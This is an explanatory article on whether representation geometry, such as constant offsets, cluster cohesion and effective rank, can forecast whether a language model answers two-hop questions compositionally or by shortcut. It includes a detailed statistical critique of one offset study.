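# Predicting a model's internal strategy from representation geometry before running it

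## What is a model's internal strategy, and what could be known about it in advance?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and it can often reach the same correct answer by more than one route. For example, John Boyne, the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, was born in 1971. A model asked when the book's author was born can identify Boyne from the title and then recall his birth year, or it can go straight from the title to "1971" without identifying Boyne. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which route the model took. A model's internal strategy is the route it takes inside the network from input to answer.

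Researchers usually find out which strategy a model used by running it on the question and examining its internal state. A smaller line of research tries to forecast the strategy, or something close to it, from the geometry of the model's representations. A representation is a vector, or long list of numbers, that encodes a word, an input or an intermediate result. Each one is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A set of these points has a shape, which depends on how tightly they cluster and how closely their directions align. If some shape reliably accompanied memorized shortcuts, an auditor could measure it instead of tracing the computation behind every answer.

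### Two routes to one answer

A two-hop task is a question whose answer takes two chained steps. A function *f* turns the input *x* (the book) into an intermediate result *f(x)* (the author), and a function *g* turns that into the answer *g(f(x))* (the birth year). *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies 18 such tasks. It calls a computation compositional if the model computes *f(x)* along the way, and direct if the model shows no readily detectable representation of *f(x)*. A computation would therefore count as direct even if the model encoded the author, Boyne, in a form the researcher's method cannot detect.

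Compositional computation occurs in commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to a summary of the work, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model determined internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with the idea "say a capital" to predict Austin.

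Shortcuts can arise in several ways. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) uses the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together in the training text, so that the model links the two without recalling any year. Or the model may guess the United States because that answer is frequent.

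All of this concerns latent reasoning, in which the model must answer at once. If it may write out its steps first (chain of thought), the author's name appears in the text. Older models rarely managed two latent hops except by a shortcut. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions that chain largely unrelated facts, so that memorized answers are of little use. One example asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, and 60% when the prompt ended in meaningless filler that gave it more room to compute. Newer models have gone further.

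In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model answered at least 99.1% of one-hop birth-year questions correctly when the prompt held no extra background text. On the two-hop version, most scored near chance, and only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. The studies below take their geometric measurements on language models of roughly 14 billion parameters or fewer, even where they also test the accuracy of much larger ones. Some of those measurements therefore come from models near the size at which a compositional strategy first appears.

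### From text to vectors and back

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model then replaces each token with its vector from the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. A stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

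Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each position can use the hidden states at earlier positions but not later ones. The hidden state at the word "Pyjamas" therefore doesn't depend on the text that follows it. The unembedding matrix, which also holds one vector per token, converts the final layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", the token "Rome" gets the highest score. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to scores, and the model does one for every token it produces.

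To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71, and that of (1, 0) and (0, 3) is 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

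### Reading the strategy off a running model

Testing a forecast of a model's strategy requires a way to establish which strategy the model actually used. Researchers mostly use two methods for this.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though it were the final one, and lists the tokens that score highest. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the layer 20 state at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. For the book question, a researcher would look for "John" to rise toward the top in the middle layers before "1971" ranks first. Khandelwal and Pavlick measure this with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, one half for the second, and so on, and take the intermediate result's highest value across layers.

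The lens can mislead in both directions. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked token. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and could read the intermediate result out of them well before the models could reason with it.

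Activation patching goes further by intervening on the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values stored from a run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. The basic experiment takes three forward passes. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and stores a hidden state. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome", and repeats that second run with the stored state replacing the one at the same layer and position. If the output changes to "Paris", the stored state was enough to cause the change.

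Showing that a model used the *author* takes a little more care. Suppose a researcher moves a hidden state from the Boyne question into a question about the author of *1984*, and the output changes from 1903 to 1971. The state may have carried Boyne, or it may already have carried the year. The researcher can distinguish these cases by taking the state from a question with the same first hop but a different second one, such as the author's birthplace. If the output still changes to Boyne's birth year, the state must have held Boyne, because finding his birthplace doesn't require the year. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked their labels with this kind of design.

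Patching also has limits, mostly because researchers tend to patch one site at a time, while a network may combine several. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the effect for idealized connections. In one class of possible interactions, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions when two sites are involved and 71.4% with five. The labels "direct" and "compositional" therefore contain measurement error, and a predictor that matched them perfectly would reproduce that error.

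### The geometric features

The simplest candidate is a constant offset, also known as a translation. Write *e* for the embedding of a book title and *u* for the unembedding vector of its author's birth year. An offset exists if one fixed vector *t*, added to the *e* of any book, lands near the right *u*. The best-fitting *t* by least squares is just the average difference over *n* known pairs:

$$t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - e_i)$$

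The score is the average cosine similarity between *e + t* and *u* on pairs left out of the fit. Titles are several tokens long, so Khandelwal and Pavlick average their token embeddings, and they represent an answer by its first token. The idea behind the predictor is that if such a *t* exists, the layers in between could get from title to year by adding it, without needing to identify the author.

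Clustering concerns the intermediate result itself. *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and *The Heart's Invisible Furies* both lead to John Boyne. If a model works through the author, one would expect it to hold much the same hidden state for Boyne whichever book the question names. Ye and colleagues collect the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of questions that share an intermediate result, all from the same layer and position, compute their average *c*, and define cohesion as

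$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, c)$$

A value near 1 means the directions are closely aligned. Another score compares the same average *c* with hidden states from facts that the model learned individually and that never appeared in a two-hop training question.

A third family looks at the angle between the concepts a question combines. Its rationale is superposition: networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so some features must share directions. In theory a perfect decoder can still separate them if only a few are active at once. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, argue that real networks decode with noise, and that active features which overlap then disturb one another. Their score, compositional interference, takes the set *S* of feature directions $a_i$ that matter for a question and finds the one that overlaps most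 with the rest:

$$CI = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

For two directions, this value is half the absolute cosine between them, so it is 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when they coincide. Raw hidden states group by prompt type and other context, which obscures the angles of interest, so Lu and colleagues subtract each group's average before measuring.

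Anisotropy and effective rank describe a whole collection of vectors, without reference to any particular question. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes anisotropy as a crowding of representations into a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated content. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. Anisotropy also affects how to interpret other scores. If unrelated hidden states already have a similarity of 0.6, a cohesion of 0.7 is weak evidence of a cluster. Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect. Bernas and colleagues cite later work that softens this view, on the grounds that perfectly even spacing can be incompatible with clusters and that a few dominant directions may help a model generalize.

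Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix really uses. Every matrix has singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which give its strength along each of its main directions. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and compute

$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

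Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Three with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, because the first makes up most of the total. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank by the largest rank the matrix could have, so that matrices of different sizes can be compared. They apply this measure mainly to the unembedding matrix.

The last feature, the dimension of a class cluster, comes from image recognition. Feed a network many pictures of dogs, record its hidden state for each just before the final classification, and the result is a cloud of points for "dog". A common measure of the cloud's dimension is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the cloud along its *k*-th main direction, the ratio is

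$$PR = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

A cloud that spreads equally in three directions scores 3, and one shaped like a needle scores close to 1.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, prefer a version that gives more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. They project the clouds onto random subspaces and ask how few dimensions suffice for a flat boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. That critical number depends on the number of classes *P* and three properties of the clouds:

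$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

Here $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of a cloud and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is its spread relative to its center. $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ is a "utility" between 0 and 1 that approaches 0 when training has compressed each cloud far more than separation requires.

### What "before running it" can mean

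On the strictest reading, a forecast may use only the model's weights. Effective rank meets this standard, since the unembedding matrix is available as soon as training ends. The offset nearly meets it, because it uses only the embedding and unembedding matrices from the model. But fitting it also requires a list of books with the correct birth years, so it can't be used for questions whose answers nobody has yet.

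A looser reading allows the prediction to use hidden states from the component questions. Lu and colleagues run the model on "author of *1984*" and on "birth year of George Orwell", measure the interference between the two hidden states, and predict what will happen when a user asks for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The more combinations there are, the more tests this avoids. For a thousand facts and twenty languages, one measurement per fact and one per language replace 20,000 separate tests. The method still needs some tuning because the best layer to measure varies, so Lu and colleagues choose it using a 10% validation set.

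Cohesion is a borderline case. Ye and colleagues give their models symbolic questions in the order entity, first relation, second relation. They point out that the hidden state over the first relation is the same whether or not a second one follows, because a transformer's hidden states don't depend on later tokens. In principle, one could therefore measure cohesion there without asking a two-hop question. English often reverses the order ("the birth year of the author of..."), and then the hidden states are no longer the same.

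Chou and colleagues use a model's hidden states on data like its training material (in-distribution data) to predict its behavior on data that differ in kind (out-of-distribution data). They train image classifiers on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and measure the class clusters using only images from those categories. From these measurements, they predict how useful the same representations will be for sorting images of categories absent from training.

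Finally, the forecast may concern a model that does not exist yet. Developers commonly pretrain a network on general text and then fine-tune it on a narrower task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found two things that predict how much a feature will influence the fine-tuned model's decisions: how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

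Most published predictors thus need some forward passes. What they avoid is running the model on the very cases whose outcome they forecast.

### Strategy, correctness and generalization

A geometric predictor may forecast the strategy a model uses, whether its answer is right, or how well its performance carries over to new kinds of data. These do not always go together. A model that has memorized an answer uses direct computation whether it memorized the correct year, "1971", or a wrong one. Compositional runs can also fail. Models often miss a two-hop question although they answer each hop correctly on its own, a shortfall known as the compositionality gap. Studies surveyed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model may retrieve the right intermediate result but not use it in its higher layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relation between strategy and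 accuracy across their tasks.

A model that works through the author would probably generalize better to unfamiliar combinations of facts than one that has memorized pairs. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect this too but did not test it.

The studies differ in what they put in and in which outcome they check:

| Feature | What the measurement needs | Outcome tested | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Embedding and unembedding weights, known answers | Strategy | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
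| Cohesion | Hidden states that share an intermediate result | Accuracy on unseen two-hop questions | Ye and colleagues |
| Compositional interference | Hidden states on component questions | Errors on the combined question | Lu and colleagues |
| Effective rank, anisotropy | Unembedding weights | Prediction error on familiar and unfamiliar text | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Class-cluster dimension | Hidden states on familiar images | Accuracy on new image classes | Chou and colleagues |

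Only the offset study in this table tests a forecast of strategy. The others forecast correctness or generalization, and inferring how the model computes from those results requires a further argument. Chou and colleagues make such an argument when they interpret low cluster dimension as a sign that a classifier relies on a few features, such as the grass behind a cow. However, their experiments measured accuracy on new classes and did not establish which features the classifiers used. Lovering and colleagues' work on extractability comes closer to forecasting strategy, because identifying the feature that influences a decision gives at least a coarse description of the strategy.

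Three statistics recur in the results. The first, r², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing yields 0.5. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the share of flagged cases that are real failures as the predictor flags more cases. Lu and colleagues explain that guessing yields a PR-AUC equal to the model's failure rate, so 0.6 is a strong result for a model that fails 10% of the time but no better than guessing for one that fails 60% of the time.

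## Does a constant offset from question to answer predict that a model skips the intermediate step?

Khandelwal and Pavlick (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) found that language models solve some two-step tasks in two steps but not others. Their best candidate for explaining the difference was a constant offset, which is a single vector that leads from every input to its answer. The closer a task came to having one, the less trace they found of an intermediate result inside the model. In Llama 3 3B, an open model from Meta, a measure of this closeness accounted for 65% of the variation in strategy between tasks (r² = 0.65).

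This is the most direct evidence so far that representation geometry can predict a model's strategy. But the figure comes from only twelve tasks, and a simpler explanation may account for part of it.

### Eighteen tasks and the compositionality gap

Half of the study's 18 tasks ask for facts: the birth year of the person behind a book, song or film; the capital of the country where a park or landmark is located; the founder or founding year of a person's university; and the chief executive or headquarters of a product's maker. Three more ask for the opposite of an English word in Spanish, German or French, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Four end by doubling a number, for example after adding 10 or 100 to it. Of the last two, one requires reversing a shortened word and the other requires naming a color after rotating its hue.

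The prompts give examples without stating the task. For the book task, the model gets ten titles, each followed by a year, and then an eleventh title. It has to infer that each year is the author's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose this format because a prompt that mentions "the author" might push the model toward identifying the author. People who ask a chatbot when a book's author was born mention the author, so the mix of strategies could differ in ordinary use.

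The study first measures the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues described in GPT-3 models in 2022. This is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose hops it answers correctly one at a time. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of questions for which the model answered every hop correctly did not correlate with the share it also combined correctly (r² = 0.00).

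Larger models generally did better. On a subset of four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, though the 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one. In OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Models that wrote out their reasoning first also did better. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly. For DeepSeek's models, the gap was 31% with reasoning and 41% without.

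Those models are now old, and newer ones manage longer chains without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly with filler text in the prompt, while GPT-4 answered 3.9%. Small models still do much worse on combined questions than on single hops. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 chains. They answered nearly all the individual hops correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions on the first phrasing. Their typical error was to give the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, so in these cases they seem to have stopped after the first step.

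### How the study labels a strategy

To label a run, Khandelwal and Pavlick apply the logit lens at every layer and at each token of the query, from the start of the title to just before the answer. They compute the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result each time and keep the highest. For "Heartbreak Hotel", whose singer Elvis Presley was born in 1935, they look for the first token of his name.

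Some tasks have two possible intermediate results, and either one counts. For example, a model can translate "bogus" into Spanish and then find the opposite, or find the opposite first and then translate it. The study drops questions in which two of the quantities start with the same token, because the lens could not distinguish them. It also keeps only questions for which the model correctly answers both the whole question and each hop separately.

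By this measure, nearly every question in the antonym-then-Spanish task was compositional, with the English antonym appearing in the middle layers before its translation. In the film task, nearly all questions were direct, and the birth year appeared without any readable trace of the director. Even similar tasks could differ. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it left different traces from adding 100 and doubling it, and scores in the version with 100 varied widely between questions.

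Across all tasks, 82% of questions scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. For the other models tested, the share was between 77% and 85%. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe this as a two-peaked distribution, which fits the idea of two distinct mechanisms. Some of the split probably comes from the scale, though. A score between 0.1 and 0.5 requires a best rank between third and tenth, which is a narrow band in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Even if the strength of the intermediate result varied smoothly between questions, few questions might fall in that band.

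### Fitting the offset

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick compute an offset by averaging the difference between answer vectors and input vectors over 100 examples. They score the task by the average cosine similarity between the prediction and the correct answer on the remaining examples.

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions and two examples were enough for the fit. In task A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the answers (2, 2) and (1, 3). Both answers differ from their inputs by (1, 2), so that is the offset. Adding it to a new input at (2, 1) gives (3, 3). If the correct answer is at (3, 3), the cosine is 1, a perfect score for the task.

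Task B has the same inputs, but the answers are (0, 2) and (3, 1). The differences are (−1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (1, 1), which resembles neither of them. Adding it to the new input (2, 1) gives (3, 2). If the correct answer is (−2, 3), it is at right angles to (3, 2) and the score is 0.

A model could solve task A by adding the same vector for every input, without computing an intermediate result. No single vector solves task B, so the model has to do something that depends on the input. It could identify an intermediate result, but it could also memorize each title and year pair, which would be direct computation too but need not produce an offset. An offset is therefore a reason to expect direct computation, while the lack of one is a weaker reason to expect compositional computation.

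Based on this, Khandelwal and Pavlick offer the broader hypothesis that a model treats whatever its training has represented well as a basic operation, even if a person would divide it into two steps, and composes only when it has no such operation. "Birth year of the film's director" could then be as basic to the model as "director of the film". How training would produce such offsets is a separate question from whether they predict anything.

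### The results across five models

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the comparison on four other models, including a version of Llama 3 3B trained to follow instructions. They also tried a more flexible predictor that applies a general linear map, which can rotate and stretch the input, instead of adding a fixed vector. All figures in the table except those in the last column are r² values across tasks.

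| Model | Offset and strategy | Linear map and strategy | Accuracy and strategy | Questions near either extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 85% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 77% |

The offset averages 0.66 and the linear map 0.53. A linear map between spaces with thousands of dimensions has millions of parameters, and 100 examples are too few to determine them. This is one likely reason the linear map does worse despite being more flexible. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models represent these tasks as translations rather than as more general linear maps. Khandelwal and Pavlick leave that question to future work.

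They also fitted an offset to each hop separately in Llama 3 3B. The score for the first hop, such as book to author, had almost no relation to strategy (r² = 0.02), while the score for the second hop, such as author to birth year, had a fairly strong one (r² = 0.51). This is surprising if the offset is supposed to bypass the author.

Strategy predicted accuracy poorly in most of the models. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all tasks, the intermediate result showed up more clearly in correct runs than in incorrect ones. When they separated the tasks, many incorrect runs showed it too, and they attribute the pooled difference mostly to an uneven mix of tasks. The offset score predicted accuracy even less well, with an r² of 0.10 in Llama 3 3B and at most 0.20 in the other models, which is too weak for an auditor to use it to find wrong answers.

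A different kind of experiment found a closer link between intermediate results and accuracy. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests whether models can use an edited fact to answer two-hop questions. With three of the editing methods, the models answered 36% to 45% of questions correctly when the intermediate's hidden state resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% when it did not. The link is probably closer because the models cannot have learned a shortcut to the new answer. If an edit gives a book a new author, for example, the training text cannot have linked the book to that author's birth year, so the model must identify the author first. With ordinary facts, a model can reach the right answer with or without the intermediate step.

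### Do the strategy labels hold up?

A correlation with strategy is only as reliable as the strategy labels. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked theirs with a second method of reading hidden states, the token identity patchscope. The researcher gives the model a prompt in which random tokens each appear twice in a row, to set up a pattern of repetition, then replaces the hidden state at the last position with the one under study. The model tends to "repeat" whichever token that hidden state encodes. The patchscope's inventors proposed it as closer to the model's own processing than the logit lens.

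With the other labelling method, the same tasks tended to show intermediate results. But the correlation with the offset score fell by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.30, and for the linear map it fell from 0.52 to 0.34. The method that gives the lower correlations is supposedly the more faithful one.

Activation patching gave the labels some causal support. Khandelwal and Pavlick copied a hidden state from a run that asked for the German opposite of one word into a run that asked for the Spanish opposite of another. If the copied state held the first word's English antonym, the output should shift toward the Spanish translation of that antonym. That translation rose by 0.20 on average, but the German translation also rose, by 0.24, and the original answer fell by 0.95. The hidden state seems to have contained both the antonym and some information about German, and inserting it disrupted the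 original answer far more than it promoted a new one.

The effects were smaller for the product tasks, though larger on questions labelled compositional than on those labelled direct. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly transferred the other run's final answer, which is little evidence about intermediate results. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the experiment preliminary. They also copied only hidden states from which the intermediate result could already be clearly decoded with the logit lens. If Llama 3 3B encodes a film's director in a form that the logit lens cannot decode, this experiment would not detect it either.

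The lens may miss an intermediate result that the model does compute, because it tests for only a single token. For *Cape Fear*, that is the first token of "Martin Scorsese". A model might well represent Scorsese as a particular person without pointing toward the word "Martin" in any layer. An English antonym, by contrast, is usually a common word with its own token. The difference between the film task and the antonym task could therefore partly reflect how easily the lens can detect their intermediate results.

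Newer methods could help settle this. *J-Lens* explains that the logit lens assumes vectors in early layers use the same coordinates as those in the final layer. Anthropic's Jacobian lens tries to correct for changes in coordinates between layers. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Anthropic claims that both lenses can find intermediate results and that the Jacobian lens does so better. The review reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, whereas *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on the much older GPT-2. *R-Lens*, which aims to make the method more faithful in early layers, uses two-hop questions as a test, including one that asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, where the lens should reveal "Mars". Relabelling the offset study's tasks with such a lens would show whether the film task still looks direct.

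### From twelve data points to a forecast

The correlation for Llama 3 3B covers 12 of the 18 tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick excluded tasks with fewer than ten questions that the model answered correctly both in full and hop by hop. This removed the song task, both university tasks, the color task, the word-reversal task and the remainder-doubling task.

With so few points, the uncertainty is large. A standard way to estimate it is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into a quantity *z* whose error is roughly normal:

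$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 12 tasks, the 95% interval for the r² of 0.65 is about 0.19 to 0.89. To calculate it, we convert the correlation, which is 0.81 in magnitude, to a Fisher *z* of 1.12. The standard error is 0.33, so the interval for *z* is 0.46 to 1.77, which we convert back to r². For the patchscope labels, with an r² of 0.30, the same calculation gives an interval that includes zero correlation.

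Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the tasks were independent. The 12 tasks belong to about five families: three antonym tasks, three that double a number, two about birth years, two about capitals and two about products. Tasks in a family share a hop and often the same kind of answer. If each family counted as one observation, even a correlation as strong as 0.81 would be compatible with chance. That count is pessimistic, since tasks within a family can differ, as the two addition tasks do, so the effective number of observations is somewhere between about five and 12.

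The four other models agree, which suggests that the result is not a quirk of one network. But all five were tested on the same pool of tasks, so any peculiarity of those tasks would affect all five results. Testing one model on 30 new tasks would provide better evidence than testing 30 new models on the same tasks.

Nobody has also yet fitted this correlation on some tasks and used it to predict the strategy on others. If we take the 0.65 at face value, the typical error in estimating a task's strategy score would be about 59% of the error from guessing the average every time. That is useful but imprecise, and it applies only to whole tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a poor fit on an individual question may indicate that the model memorized it only weakly, but they did not test whether the offset can predict the strategy question by question. In the task that adds 100 and doubles,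 the scores vary widely, so a task-level forecast would be a poor guide to any given question.

Besides the need for known answers, another practical obstacle is that the study covers only questions the model answered correctly, and one cannot know which those are before running the model.

### Would answers that lie close together score well anyway?

Authors' birth years are similar to one another, so their vectors may lie close together. If they do, an offset from book titles to the general region of years will land near the right year for every book, even if it contains no information about who wrote what. A high score would then reflect the similarity of the answers rather than a relation between books and years.

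The arithmetic of the fit makes this a serious concern. Write $\bar{e}$ for the average input vector and $\bar{u}$ for the average answer vector in the fitting examples. The best offset is just the difference between these averages, $t = \bar{u} - \bar{e}$. If someone shuffled the answers so that every book had the wrong birth year, both averages would stay the same, and so would the offset. The correct pairing matters only in the scoring step. There, before the division by the vectors' lengths, the similarity between the prediction and the correct answer *u* has two parts:

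$$(e + t)\cdot u = \bar{u}\cdot u + (e - \bar{e})\cdot u$$

The first part measures how close the answer is to the average answer. Only the second part depends on which book the question is about. When the answers are tightly clustered, the first part can dominate.

A third toy task illustrates this. The inputs are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the answers are now close together, at (10, 9) and (9, 10). Adding the offset, (9, 9), to each input gives its answer exactly. If we swap the answers so that each input has the wrong one, the average offset is still (9, 9), and the cosine similarity between each prediction and its new answer is still above 0.99.

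Two details of the study make the effect more likely for facts about years. First, it represents each answer by its first token, and Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1971" is "197". Authors born in 1971 and 1975 therefore have the same target vector, and all twentieth-century birth years share ten targets. Second, the study averages the token vectors of each title. Long titles contain many of the same common words, and averaging reduces the differences among the rest, so the inputs will tend to be similar too. That shrinks $e - \bar{e}$, the only part of the prediction that depends on the book. Antonym tasks have neither feature, because their inputs are single words and their answers are spread across the Spanish, German or French vocabulary.

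Closeness alone would thus give the film task a high score and the antonym tasks low ones, which matches the pattern Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute to translations. It would also explain why the second hop's offset score predicts strategy nearly as well as the combined task's, since both have the same answers. The first hop has different answers, and its score does not predict strategy. This evidence is only circumstantial, because 12 tasks are too few to distinguish 0.51 from 0.65 with any confidence.

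Research on older word vectors ran into the same problem. In those vectors, the offset from "France" to "Paris" famously resembles the offset from "China" to "Beijing". Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, pointed out that such offsets can look parallel just because countries lie in one region and capitals in another. The offset from "France" to "Beijing" might then fit the pattern just as well. They tested this on word2vec vectors by shuffling the pairs within 40 relations from a standard collection.

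For encyclopedic relations such as country and capital, the average similarity between the true steps was 0.198, and shuffling lowered it only to 0.170. When Fournier and colleagues combined the starting words of one encyclopedic relation with the end words of another, as one might pair countries with animal sounds, the average was 0.260, higher than for the true pairs. For grammatical relations such as singular and plural, shuffling lowered the average much more, from 0.295 to 0.111.

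Fournier and colleagues proposed a score that corrects for this. It is an AUROC that measures how well similarities between true steps can be distinguished from those between shuffled ones, so 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference. Grammatical relations scored 0.851 and encyclopedic ones only 0.559. In GPT-2's token vectors, encyclopedic relations scored 0.513. They still concluded that several sets of word vectors encode genuine regularities. But the regularities were weakest for relations of meaning, including the kind of factual relation that makes up half of the two-hop tasks.

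Khandelwal and Pavlick describe no shuffled-pair control, and no other correction for how close together a task's answers lie. A simple shuffled-pair control would be to score each task's offset with the correct answers and again with shuffled ones, then test whether the difference between the two scores still predicts strategy. If it does, that would be good evidence that models translate directly from input to answer. If it doesn't, the original score might still help predict strategy, because a small set of similar answers may be easier to reach without an intermediate step. But an auditor could then measure the spread of the answers directly, without computing an offset.

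The data and code are public, so this test would take little work. No one seems to have independently replicated the offset result yet. Lu and colleagues cite the study, but their score predicts a model's errors rather than its strategy.

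## Where do such offsets come from, and do they always signal a shortcut?

If a task really has a constant offset from question to answer, the most likely source is training text that mentions the question's subject and the answer together, such as a film guide that gives the director's year of birth. A model could learn that pair as a single fact, and the offset would then indicate a memorized shortcut. But networks trained on small artificial tasks develop similar geometry when they learn a general rule. An offset may therefore show that a model skips the intermediate step, but not that it memorized the answer.

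### From word analogies to linear relation decoding

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues drew attention to the near-parallel offsets in older word vectors, such as the one from "France" to "Paris". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts the debate that followed over why such offsets appear for some relations and not others.

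Language models do much more computation than word vectors, but some of it is also close to linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the hidden state *s* for a subject such as "Miles Davis" from a middle layer and tried to predict *o*, the final hidden state that yields "trumpet". They measured how *o* responds to small changes in *s*, averaged this response over eight examples of the same relation, and obtained an approximation of the form

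$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here *W* is a matrix, *b* is a constant vector, and β is a number that corrects for *W* underestimating the size of the changes. The approximation is "faithful" for a subject if it gives the same first token as the full model. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it was faithful for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, no linear method was faithful for more than 6% of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly.

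When Hernandez and colleagues only added a constant vector to *s*, they matched the model's answers much less often. They also did much worse when they applied the full map to the subject's embedding, because the early layers had not yet enriched it with facts about the subject. Khandelwal and Pavlick's offset has both limitations, since it adds a constant to an embedding. It should fit well only if the embeddings are already arranged by answer, or if the answers are so close together that almost any guess would be near them.

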